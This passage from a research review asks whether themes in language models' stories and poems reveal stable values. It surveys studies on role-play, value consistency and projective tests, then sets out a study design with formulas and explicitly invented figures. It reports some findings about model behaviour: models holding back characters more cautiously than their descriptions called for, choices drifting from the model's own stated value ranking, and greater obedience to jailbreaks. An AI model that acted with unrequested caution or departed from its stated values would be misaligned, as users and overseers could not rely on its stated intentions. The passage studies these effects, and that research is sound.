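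In about three choices out of four, the model's action without a personality was already within the range that the character's description supported. The description demonstrably changed the strength of the action in fewer than one choice in five. When the model's default fell outside the range, it was usually more cautious than the description supported. In one choice out of six, the model held back where the character would have pressed on. The characters had not forgotten who they were. In interviews conducted during the story, they scored between 87 and 96 out of 100 on average on questions about their knowledge, relationships and traits.

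The replays were also flatter and cooler than the human authors' versions, and only seven of the 240 ended with a goal achieved. This part of the evidence is less convincing because nobody steered the replays toward an ending, as a human author would. The same supporting models also decided the consequences of every action, whichever model played the characters, so they could have stalled all the stories.

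The choice-by-choice comparison avoids both problems, but it is coarse. The judge could accept two neighbouring steps on its five-step scale as in character, so an action picked at random would fit up to 40% of the time, which is still well below three in four.

Zhang and colleagues' results count against a strong version of the imitation view, because the model's own caution affected characters who were meant to be bold. But when a character's description called for crossing a line, five of the six models had the character do so about four times in five. A thief in a model's story is therefore poor evidence that the model approves of theft. Hesitation that recurs across characters as different as thieves, detectives and shopkeepers' daughters is better evidence about the model, though it could reflect difficulty moving a plot forward rather than a preference for caution.

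*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* found a similar mixture in models answering ordinary users' requests, not writing fiction. A model relied partly on the same internal components whether it expressed a value unprompted or because a prompt told it to. The components specific to prompted values also made the model more obedient in general, even to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. If fiction works the same way, a story written on request shows a model's obedience as well as any values of its own.

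### Do models have stable values at all?

If a model's values change whenever someone measures them differently, neither stories nor answers can reveal them. Four studies often relevant to this argument found large gaps between two ways of measuring the same model. They used questionnaires, dilemmas, advice, ordered arguments and psychological tasks rather than fiction, so they bear on stories only indirectly.

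#### Personality and behaviour

In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Han, Kocielnik and colleagues gave 12 post-trained models questionnaires about personality and self-control, then tasks that psychologists use to study behaviour. In one task, the model decided how many cards to turn over in a game where each extra card could bring a gain or a loss. In another, it answered a moral dilemma and then saw a user disagree, which showed how readily it gave in.

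Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction seen in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score on the questionnaire but had little or no consistent effect on how often it gave in to users.

The result about agreeableness is the stronger of the two. To test the links between traits and tasks, Han and colleagues analysed each model separately, so they were comparing runs of the same model under different prompts and temperatures. A model with perfectly steady traits would show no link, because its traits would not vary between runs. Human patterns are also an odd standard for models. In people, caution depends on extraversion, but a model could be reliably cautious in every card game regardless of its extraversion.

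#### Short and long answers

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared short and long answers from five families of small models. In the short version, a model chose between two actions in an everyday dilemma, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food. In the long version, it wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those that supported its preferred values. GPT-4o then matched each argument to values from a list of 301.

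The preferences models expressed in short answers correlated only weakly with those in long answers, though post-training improved the match somewhat. Even two long formats could disagree. Lists of 5 arguments matched lists of 10 or 20 less well than those longer lists matched each other. Preferences were also less consistent on contested social issues than in everyday dilemmas, so a single format is an unreliable guide to a model's politics.

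Part of the mismatch probably comes from the measurement. The list of values includes close neighbours, such as "respect for personal space" and "respect for boundaries", so a model's values could seem to change when GPT-4o had only switched between similar labels. The order of arguments in an essay also follows conventions, even when the model is told to put its favourites first.

#### Advice

In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) came closer to everyday use by collecting 4,941 situations in which someone wants advice. For each situation, they had a model label whether its advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of Schwartz's ten values. The model then wrote the advice, either immediately or after four steps of written reasoning, and a judge marked which values the advice encouraged or discouraged.

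The table shows how well the two matched in 500 of the situations. A perfect match would score 1.

| Model | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

All four models did better than chance but far from perfectly, and reasoning made three of them slightly less consistent. GPT-4o's reasoning often included values such as power, achievement and stimulation that did not appear in its advice.

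The gap looks smaller on the study's other measure, which adds up how far apart the two sets of labels are:

$$\text{distance} = \frac{1}{2 \times 10} \sum_{k=1}^{10} |v_k - a_k|$$

Here *v* is the label the model gave value *k* beforehand and *a* is the label for its advice, with −1 for discourage, 0 for neutral and 1 for encourage. GPT-4o's distance over all the situations was 0.1685 for immediate advice, so the differences add up to about 3.4, as if three or four of the ten values were each off by one step. The score in the table is stricter because it gives each of the three labels equal weight, however rare it is.

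Some of these misses have explanations other than hypocrisy. A short reply may have room for only three of six values a model would otherwise encourage, and the scoring counts any value left out as neutral. The judge's errors would also lower the match, since its agreement with human labels was good but imperfect (0.62 after correcting for chance).

#### The options a model has

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, show how much such results depend on the format of the questions. They ranked 16 values for each of 24 models in two ways. For stated preferences, the model compared pairs of values in the abstract, such as truthfulness and privacy. For revealed preferences, it chose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two lists:

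$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of values and *d* is the difference between a value's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

Llama 3.1 405B scored about 0.2 when it had to pick a side in both parts, and about 0.7 when it could also answer "depends" or "equal" to the abstract comparisons. With 16 values, this means that the typical difference between a value's two ranks fell from about 5.8 places to 3.6. Random rankings would give 6.5. Many of the forced answers were to comparisons on which the model had no clear preference, and these hid the agreement on the rest.

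When models could also abstain in the dilemmas, the correlations for many of them fell to around zero or below. This is only weak evidence that the models have no stable values, because many abstained so often that few decisions were left to rank. A model that answers "it depends" in most dilemmas may lack a fixed order of values, or the right answer may in fact depend on the details.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own stated ranking into its system prompt and repeated the forced choices. This didn't reliably bring the choices closer to the ranking, and the Claude models' choices moved further from it. So a model can't be relied on to follow its own description of its values, even when that description is in its prompt.

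#### A gap that people share

*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), which also used dilemmas rather than fiction, provides the strongest evidence against the view that models have no stable values. Ten models made choices in 3,000 everyday dilemmas, and the values behind those choices correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair of models. Individual people differed widely in their choices, so the dilemmas left room for disagreement.

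The link between declared values and choices was weak in both models and people, and few of us would conclude from this that people have no values. A gap between what someone says and does can mean that their values are unstable or that the questionnaire measures them badly.

These studies suggest that models can be very consistent within one format and much less consistent across formats. That is a problem for fiction as well as questionnaires, because fiction is also a format. A theme could recur across fifty stories as steadily as the choices in *Knowing But Not Doing* and still be a poor guide to the advice a model gives.

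### What picture stories show about people

Psychologists have long used stories to look for things that people won't or can't say about themselves. In a projective test, a person responds to something ambiguous, such as an inkblot, a picture or an unfinished sentence. The theory is that they fill the gaps with their own needs and conflicts. In the Thematic Apperception Test, which Henry Murray and Christiana Morgan introduced in the 1930s, people look at pictures of unclear social situations and say what is happening in each, what led up to it, what the characters think and feel, and how it ends.

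The test has been controversial for reasons that would apply to AI stories too. Dzega and colleagues explain that it originally had no standard scoring, so psychologists developed many systems. This made studies hard to compare and the test less reliable, meaning less likely to give the same result when someone else scored it or repeated it. One later system, SCORS-G, rates each story from 1 to 7 on eight scales, including self-esteem, the handling of aggression and commitment to moral standards. Trained raters can apply it fairly consistently.

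Agreement between raters doesn't show that a test is valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. Two readers could agree perfectly that a story is gloomy and both be wrong to conclude that its author is depressed. Dzega and colleagues cite studies in which two of the SCORS-G scales, one for complex characters and one for understanding why people act as they do, distinguished patients from other people. But scores on both scales also rise with intelligence, so they partly reflect how well a person can tell a story about a picture.

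The pictures also influence the stories. One card shows a figure huddled on the floor beside a gun, and people tend to tell darker stories about it whatever their character. A psychologist who used only that card would therefore judge many people to be gloomier than they are. A prompt that suggests its own theme can influence a model's stories in the same way.

### Projective tests for language models

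*AI Through the Human Lens* (2025) gave the picture test to language models and argued that it suits them. The task has no correct answer, and few of the pictures are online, so a model is less likely to repeat something it has memorised. Dzega and colleagues then ran a larger version with SCORS-G. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta each wrote 63 stories about seven of the original pictures, with a new conversation for every story.

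The models scored highest on understanding people's motives, complex characters and a coherent sense of self, averaging above 6.2 out of 7. They scored lowest on aggression, self-esteem and moral standards, averaging between 4.9 and 5.5. Dzega and colleagues suspect that training to avoid hostile content lowered these scores, but say their experiment can't distinguish trained caution from a lack of ability.

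The models' scores look more like a ranking of skill than a set of personalities. GPT-5 came first with an average of 6.7, and an older Llama model came last with 5.1. There were exceptions, such as gpt-4o-mini scoring slightly above the larger GPT-4.1. Four of the 15 models that wrote the stories, including GPT-5, also scored them. Nobody analysed what the stories said or compared the scores with the models' behaviour elsewhere, so the study can't show that the scores measure values.

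Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPT*, checked projective tests against known answers. They had a model play 15 anime characters with published personality ratings and 15 characters from a counselling dataset with known levels of depression and suicide risk. In each role, the model told stories about pictures, interpreted inkblots and completed sentences. The test materials were new because the classic tests appear in training data. One of three small models then inferred the character's traits from the replies. For comparison, the model also filled in standard questionnaires in character.

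| Method | Personality levels correct, out of 75 | Depression levels correct, out of 15 | Suicide-risk levels correct, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 28 | 2 | 3 |
| Projective tests, read by Qwen3-8B | 25 | 3 | 6 |
| Projective tests, read by Phi-4-mini | 18 | 6 | 4 |
| Projective tests, read by Intern-S1-mini | 22 | 6 | 1 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that questionnaires are somewhat better for personality, and that projective tests are better for depression and suicide risk. The second conclusion is shaky, because although the questionnaires did badly on depression, the projective tests didn't clearly do well. With four possible levels, random guessing would get nearly four out of 15 right on average, and six or more about 15% of the time.

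The study's other main finding has a similar problem. When the prompt described a confidential counselling session and asked for honest answers, 88% of the changes in the questionnaire's suicide-risk levels went toward "healthier". The projective tests showed no consistent shift. But random results wouldn't shift consistently either, and the projective results for depression and suicide risk agreed with earlier results from the same tests at about chance level. Wang and colleagues attribute this poor agreement to the small sample. The results fit the first view's prediction that indirect tests will escape a bias toward respectable answers, but they also fit a test that measures very little.

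The characters in this study had assigned personalities, so even a perfect result would show that stories can reveal which role a model is playing, not that they reveal values it has without one.

### How far the comparison with people goes

Models have some advantages over people as subjects. A researcher can show a model the same picture a thousand times in an afternoon, and unlike a person, the model won't remember having seen it before. A large enough sample could remove much of the unreliability that comes from having only a few stories per person. Researchers can also change one word of the instructions and see how the story changes, and for open models they can compare versions from before and after post-training.

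There is less reason to expect stories to reveal a model's values than a person's. Projective tests assume that people have lasting needs and conflicts, some of them hidden. A person who tells a story about a lonely child can draw on their own childhood, but a model has learned from stories about lonely children, and nobody has established that it has anything like a hidden need to project. Companies do train models to hold back in political answers, which is a little like a person's reserve. But without this training, a model might express a range of common opinions instead of one suppressed view.

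People also pick up storytelling mainly from everyday life, while models learn it from text and from raters who reward good writing. If even the stories people tell about pictures partly measure ability, a model's stories could measure ability and training almost entirely.

### Does a theme predict what a model does elsewhere?

The three views make different predictions. Suppose some models' stories favour tradition much more than other models' stories do. If fiction reveals values that trained answers hide, those models should also lean toward tradition when they advise users or choose between actions, and their stories should predict this better than their answers to direct questions do. If fiction is imitation, the stories should predict other stories in the same genre and little else. If models have no stable values, neither stories nor answers should predict much outside their own format.

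A limited search found no study that tests whether a value in a model's fiction predicts its advice or choices. In the closest study, *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) tested whether short tests of gender bias predict what models, now old, write in realistic tasks. One short test measured how likely a model was to continue "accountant is" with a male or a female word. The realistic tasks were bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, profiles of imaginary software users, and exercises for people learning English. Each model wrote at least 30 texts per task for each of 40 jobs, or at least 1,200 bedtime stories.

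The short tests did not predict bias in the stories. Among three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three measures in the short tests. In the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, while a size picked at random would be the least biased in three on average. The results for four Google models were similar.

The bedtime stories didn't predict the other tasks either. A model whose stories were relatively fair could still write biased profiles or exercises, even though all three tasks concerned the same jobs and Lum and colleagues scored them the same way. With only seven models, the study could have missed a moderate relationship. But if stories revealed a general disposition, we would expect a clear relationship between tasks this similar. Advice to a real user differs from a bedtime story much more than a profile of an imaginary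 accountant does.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, models wrote similar essays but acted differently, which supports the same conclusion, but neither result rules out that some themes carry over from a model's fiction to its other behavior. Caution may be a good theme to test, because it appeared across very different characters in Zhang and colleagues' replays. Grok and a Mistral model also rejected most of the Swiss referendum proposals that Barmettler put to them, which looks like a similar reluctance to act. But nobody has checked whether the models that write the most hesitant characters also vote no, or tell a user with a risky plan to wait.

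## What kind of study could show a value orientation?

The missing study would check whether a theme in a model's poems also appears in its advice and choices. Most of the methods it needs already exist in research on creativity, political bias and language testing. For example, researchers could use them to test whether a particular model's poems favour harmony over conflict.

### Settling the claim in advance

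Researchers have to define harmony before they generate any poems, because almost anyone who reads a few hundred could find it in them, whether in a calm lake, a reconciled family or a neat rhyme. They could build a dispute with an open outcome into every prompt, for example "Write a poem about two sisters who inherit one house." A poem would score 1 if it presents keeping or restoring the peace as the better course, and 0 otherwise. A calm lake alone would not count, because it doesn't require anyone to give something up.

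The rule also needs examples of hard cases. If one sister gives in and regrets it for the rest of her life, the peace holds but the poem presents it as a loss, so the poem would score 0. How a study handles such cases can greatly change its results. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), two LLM judges disagreed about whether a light-hearted non-answer about pizza expressed a view. DeepSeek's refusal rate on this harmless control topic was 90% when the study combined both judges and 18% when it used GPT-5.5 alone.

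The researchers would then publish the prompts, the rule and the result that would count against the claim. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues registered their predictions this way, including one that politically loaded wording would shift written answers more than multiple-choice ones. For nine of the ten models, it shifted multiple-choice answers more. Because the prediction was on record, readers can see that it failed.

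### Many prompts, fewer repeats

Each prompt has a tendency of its own. The sisters may make up in most poems, while a prompt about a strike may lead to more poems in which holding out is right. If the researchers use *P* prompts and draw *S* poems from each, the variance of the average score is

$$\text{variance} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{P \times S}$$

Here *σ_b* is the standard deviation between the prompts' true averages, and *σ_w* is the standard deviation between poems from the same prompt. The square root of the variance is the standard error, which measures how far the study's average is likely to be from the average over all the prompts the researchers might have written.

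Suppose the two standard deviations are 0.2 and 0.4. These numbers are invented, but they would fit a theme that appears in about 72% of poems.

| Prompts | Poems per prompt | Total poems | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.064 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.024 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.014 |

The margin of error is about 40 percentage points either way with one prompt and about 5 with 100. The one-prompt study would look much more precise than that, because its thousand poems would show how the model writes about the two sisters to within 2.5 points, but they would reveal nothing about strikes.

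In this example, adding prompts helps more than adding repeats, even though the poems vary twice as much within a prompt as the averages do between prompts. Extra repeats shrink only the second term of the formula, while extra prompts shrink both. The correlation between poems from the same prompt is 0.04/0.20, or 0.2, so by the formula used earlier for songs on an album, 1,000 poems from one prompt carry about as much information as five poems from five different prompts. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found higher correlations, from 0.59 to 0.95, on a programming benchmark, where ten runs of one task carry about as much information as one or two independent results.

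The researchers would need a pilot to estimate the real standard deviations, because these depend on what they measure. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to list uses for a plastic bottle, giving each model ten versions of the request 100 times each. Differences between prompts explained 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were, and differences between repeats of the same prompt explained 11%. For the number of ideas, the figures were 4% and 34%. The originality score was an average over all the ideas in a reply, which smooths out much of the chance variation. A poem gets a single score, so chance would probably matter more.

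If prompts were free, the best design would use each one once. But every prompt needs checking, translating and human poems to go with it. For a fixed budget, the most efficient number of repeats is

$$S = \frac{\sigma_w}{\sigma_b} \sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of a prompt}}{\text{cost of a poem}}}$$

With the invented numbers, ten poems per prompt would be ideal if a new prompt cost 25 times as much as generating and scoring another poem.

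The 100 prompts also have to differ in more than wording. Ten rewordings of the request about the sisters provide less evidence than ten prompts on separate subjects. The researchers should vary the dispute, the wording, the form of the poem and the language, and analyze prompts about the same dispute as a group. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues grouped their results by topic, 38 of 40 effects remained statistically significant.

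Using more prompts doesn't reduce every kind of error. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), averaging reduces variation between items, wordings and repeats, but not the effects of the model, temperature and scoring method. If the model writes more reconciliations at a low temperature, a larger sample of poems at that temperature will have the same bias. The researchers would have to repeat part of the study at another temperature and with another scoring method, and report both sets of results.

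### Poems by people

A score of 72% is hard to interpret until we know how often people would reconcile the sisters. The researchers would therefore ask people to write poems to the same 100 prompts, perhaps five poems per prompt. Using the same prompts also makes the comparison more precise. A quarrel at a wedding probably pushes both people and models toward reconciliation, and comparing them prompt by prompt cancels out that shared tendency.

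The result will depend on which people they ask. *Narrative Flattening* (2026), a study of how post-training changes fiction, compares models with writers published in *The New Yorker*, 28 recruited writers who worked from prompts, and people who posted stories on a free self-publishing site. For the claim about harmony, recruited writers would be the fairest comparison because they, like the models, would write on request. They would have to write under supervision or submit drafts, because suspected AI submissions ruined Schaeffer and colleagues' attempt to collect human metaphors.

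### Hiding the author

Coders who know that a model wrote a poem may read it differently. Haverals and Martin (2025) tested this in *The human-authorship halo* using Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in 99 styles. They paired 30 of Queneau's versions with versions by GPT-4 and asked 556 people and 13 models which version in each pair better matched the intended style.

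| Labels on the passages | People who chose GPT-4's version | Models that chose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The labels moved people's choices by about 14 points and the models' choices by about 34. Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora (2026), in *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors*, found bias in the same direction when four models rated stories in Italian, but their 3,600 questionnaires covered only three stories. Both experiments were about literary quality, but labels could also affect how coders identify themes. For instance, coders who expect AI poems to be bland might see harmony in them.

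An LLM judge may favor AI stories even when they aren't labeled. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had people and one LLM judge rate 100 human and 100 AI stories without telling them who wrote each one. For novelty, people gave the human and AI stories almost the same average (3.03 and 3.18 out of 5), while the judge gave them 4.20 and 4.90. The judge rated the AI stories higher on all 11 qualities in the study. The human and AI stories came from different prompts, which may explain part of the gap, but people saw much less difference between the same stories.

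The researchers should therefore remove titles and formatting that reveal the author and, after the scoring, ask the human coders to guess who wrote each poem. If coders gave higher harmony scores to poems they thought an AI had written, whether or not one had, the scores would partly reflect the coders' expectations.

### Agreement between coders

At least two people should score the same poems independently. A common measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance:

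$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the share of poems on which the coders agree, and *p_e* is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose they agree on 88% of poems. If each coder finds harmony in half of the poems, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.76. If each finds it in only a tenth of them, chance agreement is 82% and kappa falls to 0.33.

This happens in practice. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) describes four sets of texts in which fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. The coders agreed on more than 85% of labels, but Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, was below 0.45. A low value for a rare theme therefore doesn't always mean that the coders were careless. High raw agreement doesn't show that they were careful either, because two coders who never found the theme would agree perfectly.

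### The slant of an LLM judge

People can't easily score many thousands of poems, so the researchers would probably use LLM judges for most of them. These judges often differ from people and from each other. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the average rating of three judges correlated at only 0.63 with people's left-right ratings of 100 replies, though these were chosen because the judges agreed least on them. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), judges of political bias gave identical ratings 24% of the time but were within one point of each other 88% of the time. They mostly agreed on the direction of a slant and disagreed about how strict to be.

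Agreement between judges doesn't rule out a shared slant. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested three judges on texts of known political leaning, using a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). A left-leaning text scored +50, a right-leaning one −62, and a balanced one +15.5, although the judges agreed closely throughout the study. If +15.5 is the true midpoint, Claude's score of about +25 means a lean of only about 9 points. One balanced text is too little to base a correction on, and it may not have been perfectly balanced, but this kind of check takes little work. For harmony, the researchers could write 50 pairs of poems that differ only in their endings and see whether the judge scores them differently.

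A judge can also get the total right while making many mistakes. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, had three small models label tweets. One of them, Zephyr, labelled exactly 43.0% as hate speech, which was the correct share. But it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others, and the two errors happened to cancel out:

$$0.43 \times 0.684 + 0.57 \times 0.239 \approx 0.43$$

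The errors would not cancel out in another collection. With the same error rates, Zephyr's estimate would be 33% if the true share were 20%, and 55% if it were 70%, so a real difference of 50 points would appear as 22. A harmony judge with such errors could hide most of a real gap between human and model poems.

All three of Kotte's models also labelled too many tweets about abortion as neutral. Of these tweets, 67.5% opposed abortion, but the models labelled only 28% to 44% that way. Larger models may do better, but a model judge with this bias might label a poem that favours one side of a quarrel as balanced.

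To catch such errors, people should score a few hundred of the poems, and the researchers should calculate the judge's miss and false-alarm rates separately for human and model poems, and for each language. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), disagreements between judges clustered in particular languages and topics, and one judge applied the rule for refusals backwards. Favouritism toward its own writing was less of a problem for at least one judge, Gemini, which rated its own texts 0.45 points lower than the other judges did.

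Running the same judge again does little to improve the scores. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows this with simulated ratings of short English texts. One judge with one set of instructions agreed with itself almost perfectly (0.93, where 1 is perfect), but its scores were a much less reliable guide to the scores other suitable judges and instructions would give.

| Ratings per text | Reliability |
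|---|---|
| One judge, one set of instructions, one run | 0.74 |
| One judge, one set of instructions, five runs | 0.78 |
| One judge, four sets of instructions | 0.84 |
| Two judges, two sets of instructions each | 0.88 |

The exact figures depend on the variances Kishore chose for the simulation, but the same logic applies to prompts and poems. Kishore also gave all the simulated judges a preference for longer texts. Neither the reliability figures nor the judges' high agreement with people revealed this preference. It appeared only when Kishore compared text length with the gap between the judges' scores and people's scores. Researchers could run the same check in the poetry study for length, rhyme and religious language.

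### Separating the rival explanations

If the model's poems favoured harmony in 72% of cases and people's poems did so in 55% (again, invented numbers), the difference could still be a habit in how the model writes verse, a result of training or a quirk of one version of the model.

Researchers could test whether a model resists requests that go against its apparent preference by asking for poems in which it is right to press a dispute and matching poems in which it is right to keep the peace. If the model failed to deliver the first kind 20% of the time and the second kind 4% of the time, the 16-point difference would measure its resistance. The researchers would give people the same requests, since people may also find one kind harder to write. A model might also fail because it can't write a convincing quarrel, so the researchers should separately ask for a poem with an unresolved quarrel,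 without asking for the quarrel to be presented as right. If the model can write that poem but softens the ones meant to present the quarrel as right, lack of skill doesn't explain the failures.

Weak resistance would suggest that a preference is easily overridden, but it would not disprove a value, because a peace-loving poet can write a war song for a fee. In *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026), people and models wrote stories together, and the models adapted to the people's emotional tone more than the people adapted to theirs.

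The researchers would put the same disputes into stories, speeches, letters of complaint and requests for advice, to rule out a pattern that appears only in poems. Each genre needs its own human comparison, because people are also more forgiving in elegies than in letters of complaint.

*Narrative Flattening* offers a method for the comparison of base and post-trained models suggested earlier. It gives models the first 40% to 90% of a human story and compares their continuations with the original. It found that post-training reduces variation in theme, emotion and style. This doesn't tell us which way the themes move, since training could narrow a model's endings to happy ones or to bitter ones. The poetry study would therefore have to score which way the themes shift as well as how much they vary.

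The researchers should repeat the study after an update, but first they need to run it twice on the old version to measure how much the results vary by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that few studies of updates report this variation. It cites one exception, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in which the same version of a model gave inconsistent answers in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. The researchers also have to use the same judge each time. If the judge changed along with the model writing the poems, either change could explain why the poems were rated more peaceable. Judges can differ widely, even when they are versions of the same model. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 reviewed the same research papers after being told that about 30% of submissions are accepted. Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus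 5.5 accepted 12%.

### Testing "beyond explicit answers"

Even a lean that passes all these tests might only repeat what the model says when someone asks it directly. To go beyond the explicit answers, the poems have to help predict some further behaviour that the answers don't predict as well on their own. This test needs many models. For each one, the researchers would collect a harmony score from its poems (*C*), a score from direct questions about compromise and standing firm (*Q*), and a measure of behaviour (*B*), such as how often it advises users to settle disputes in which either course is reasonable. They would then compare two predictions:

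$$B = a + bQ \qquad \text{and} \qquad B = a + bQ + cC$$

The share of the variation in behaviour that both scores explain together depends on three correlations:

$$R^2 = \frac{r_{QB}^2 + r_{CB}^2 - 2\, r_{QB}\, r_{CB}\, r_{QC}}{1 - r_{QC}^2}$$

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of answers with behaviour | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Correlation of poems with behaviour | 0.50 | 0.20 |
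| Correlation of answers with poems | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Variation explained by answers alone | 9% | 25% |
| Variation explained by answers and poems | 26% | 25% |

In the first case, the poems add 17 points. In the second, they also correlate with behaviour, but only because they partly reflect the same thing as the answers, so they add nothing. With 25 models, the gain in the first case would be statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.03), but with 12 it would not. Even 25 may be too few if many come from the same company and share their training.

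The nearest existing study used questionnaires rather than poems. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models 300 statements about habits such as refusing requests or adding disclaimers, 30 times each. People then rated samples of the models' ordinary replies. The average correlation between the models' questionnaire answers and people's ratings was 0.09. Even with the noise in the ratings, a good questionnaire could have reached 0.55 to 0.78. The highest correlation, for wordiness, was 0.40, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.70. A study of poems with the same number of models should produce intervals about as wide.

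Such a weak questionnaire would be easy to beat, so the researchers need a good one. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that answers to detailed questions predicted behaviour much better than a standard personality test did, at least within a single session. When the questions and the behaviour were in separate sessions, the answers no longer predicted sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but they still predicted some other behaviours. The questions in the poetry study should therefore be about disputes like those in the poems and the advice, and each part should take place in a fresh session.

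Even a good questionnaire is imperfect, so poems could improve predictions of a model's behaviour without revealing any further values. Suppose that the poems and the answers measure the same leaning, each with a reliability of 0.5, and that the leaning has a correlation of 0.6 with behaviour. The answers alone would explain 18% of the variation in behaviour, and the answers and poems together would explain 24%, because two noisy measurements are better than one. A second questionnaire of the same quality would also raise the figure to 24%. The researchers should therefore give the models two questionnaires and test whether the poems add more than the second one does.

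The study should also not rely on an LLM judge alone to measure behaviour. On one of Contreras's scales, which covers how well a model adapts to and engages with users, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. This is a single result of borderline significance, but it suggests that the LLM judges' ratings and the models' self-descriptions may reflect the same idea of a good assistant. Researchers could avoid this problem by using human ratings or by counting a specific behaviour, such as how often a model accepts a low offer in a simulated negotiation.

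A positive result would show that poems in general carry information that answers lack, but not that the original model prefers harmony. Evidence of that preference would require the model's own poems to be more peaceful than people's across the 100 prompts, and its advice to favour settling disputes more than its answers about compromise would predict.
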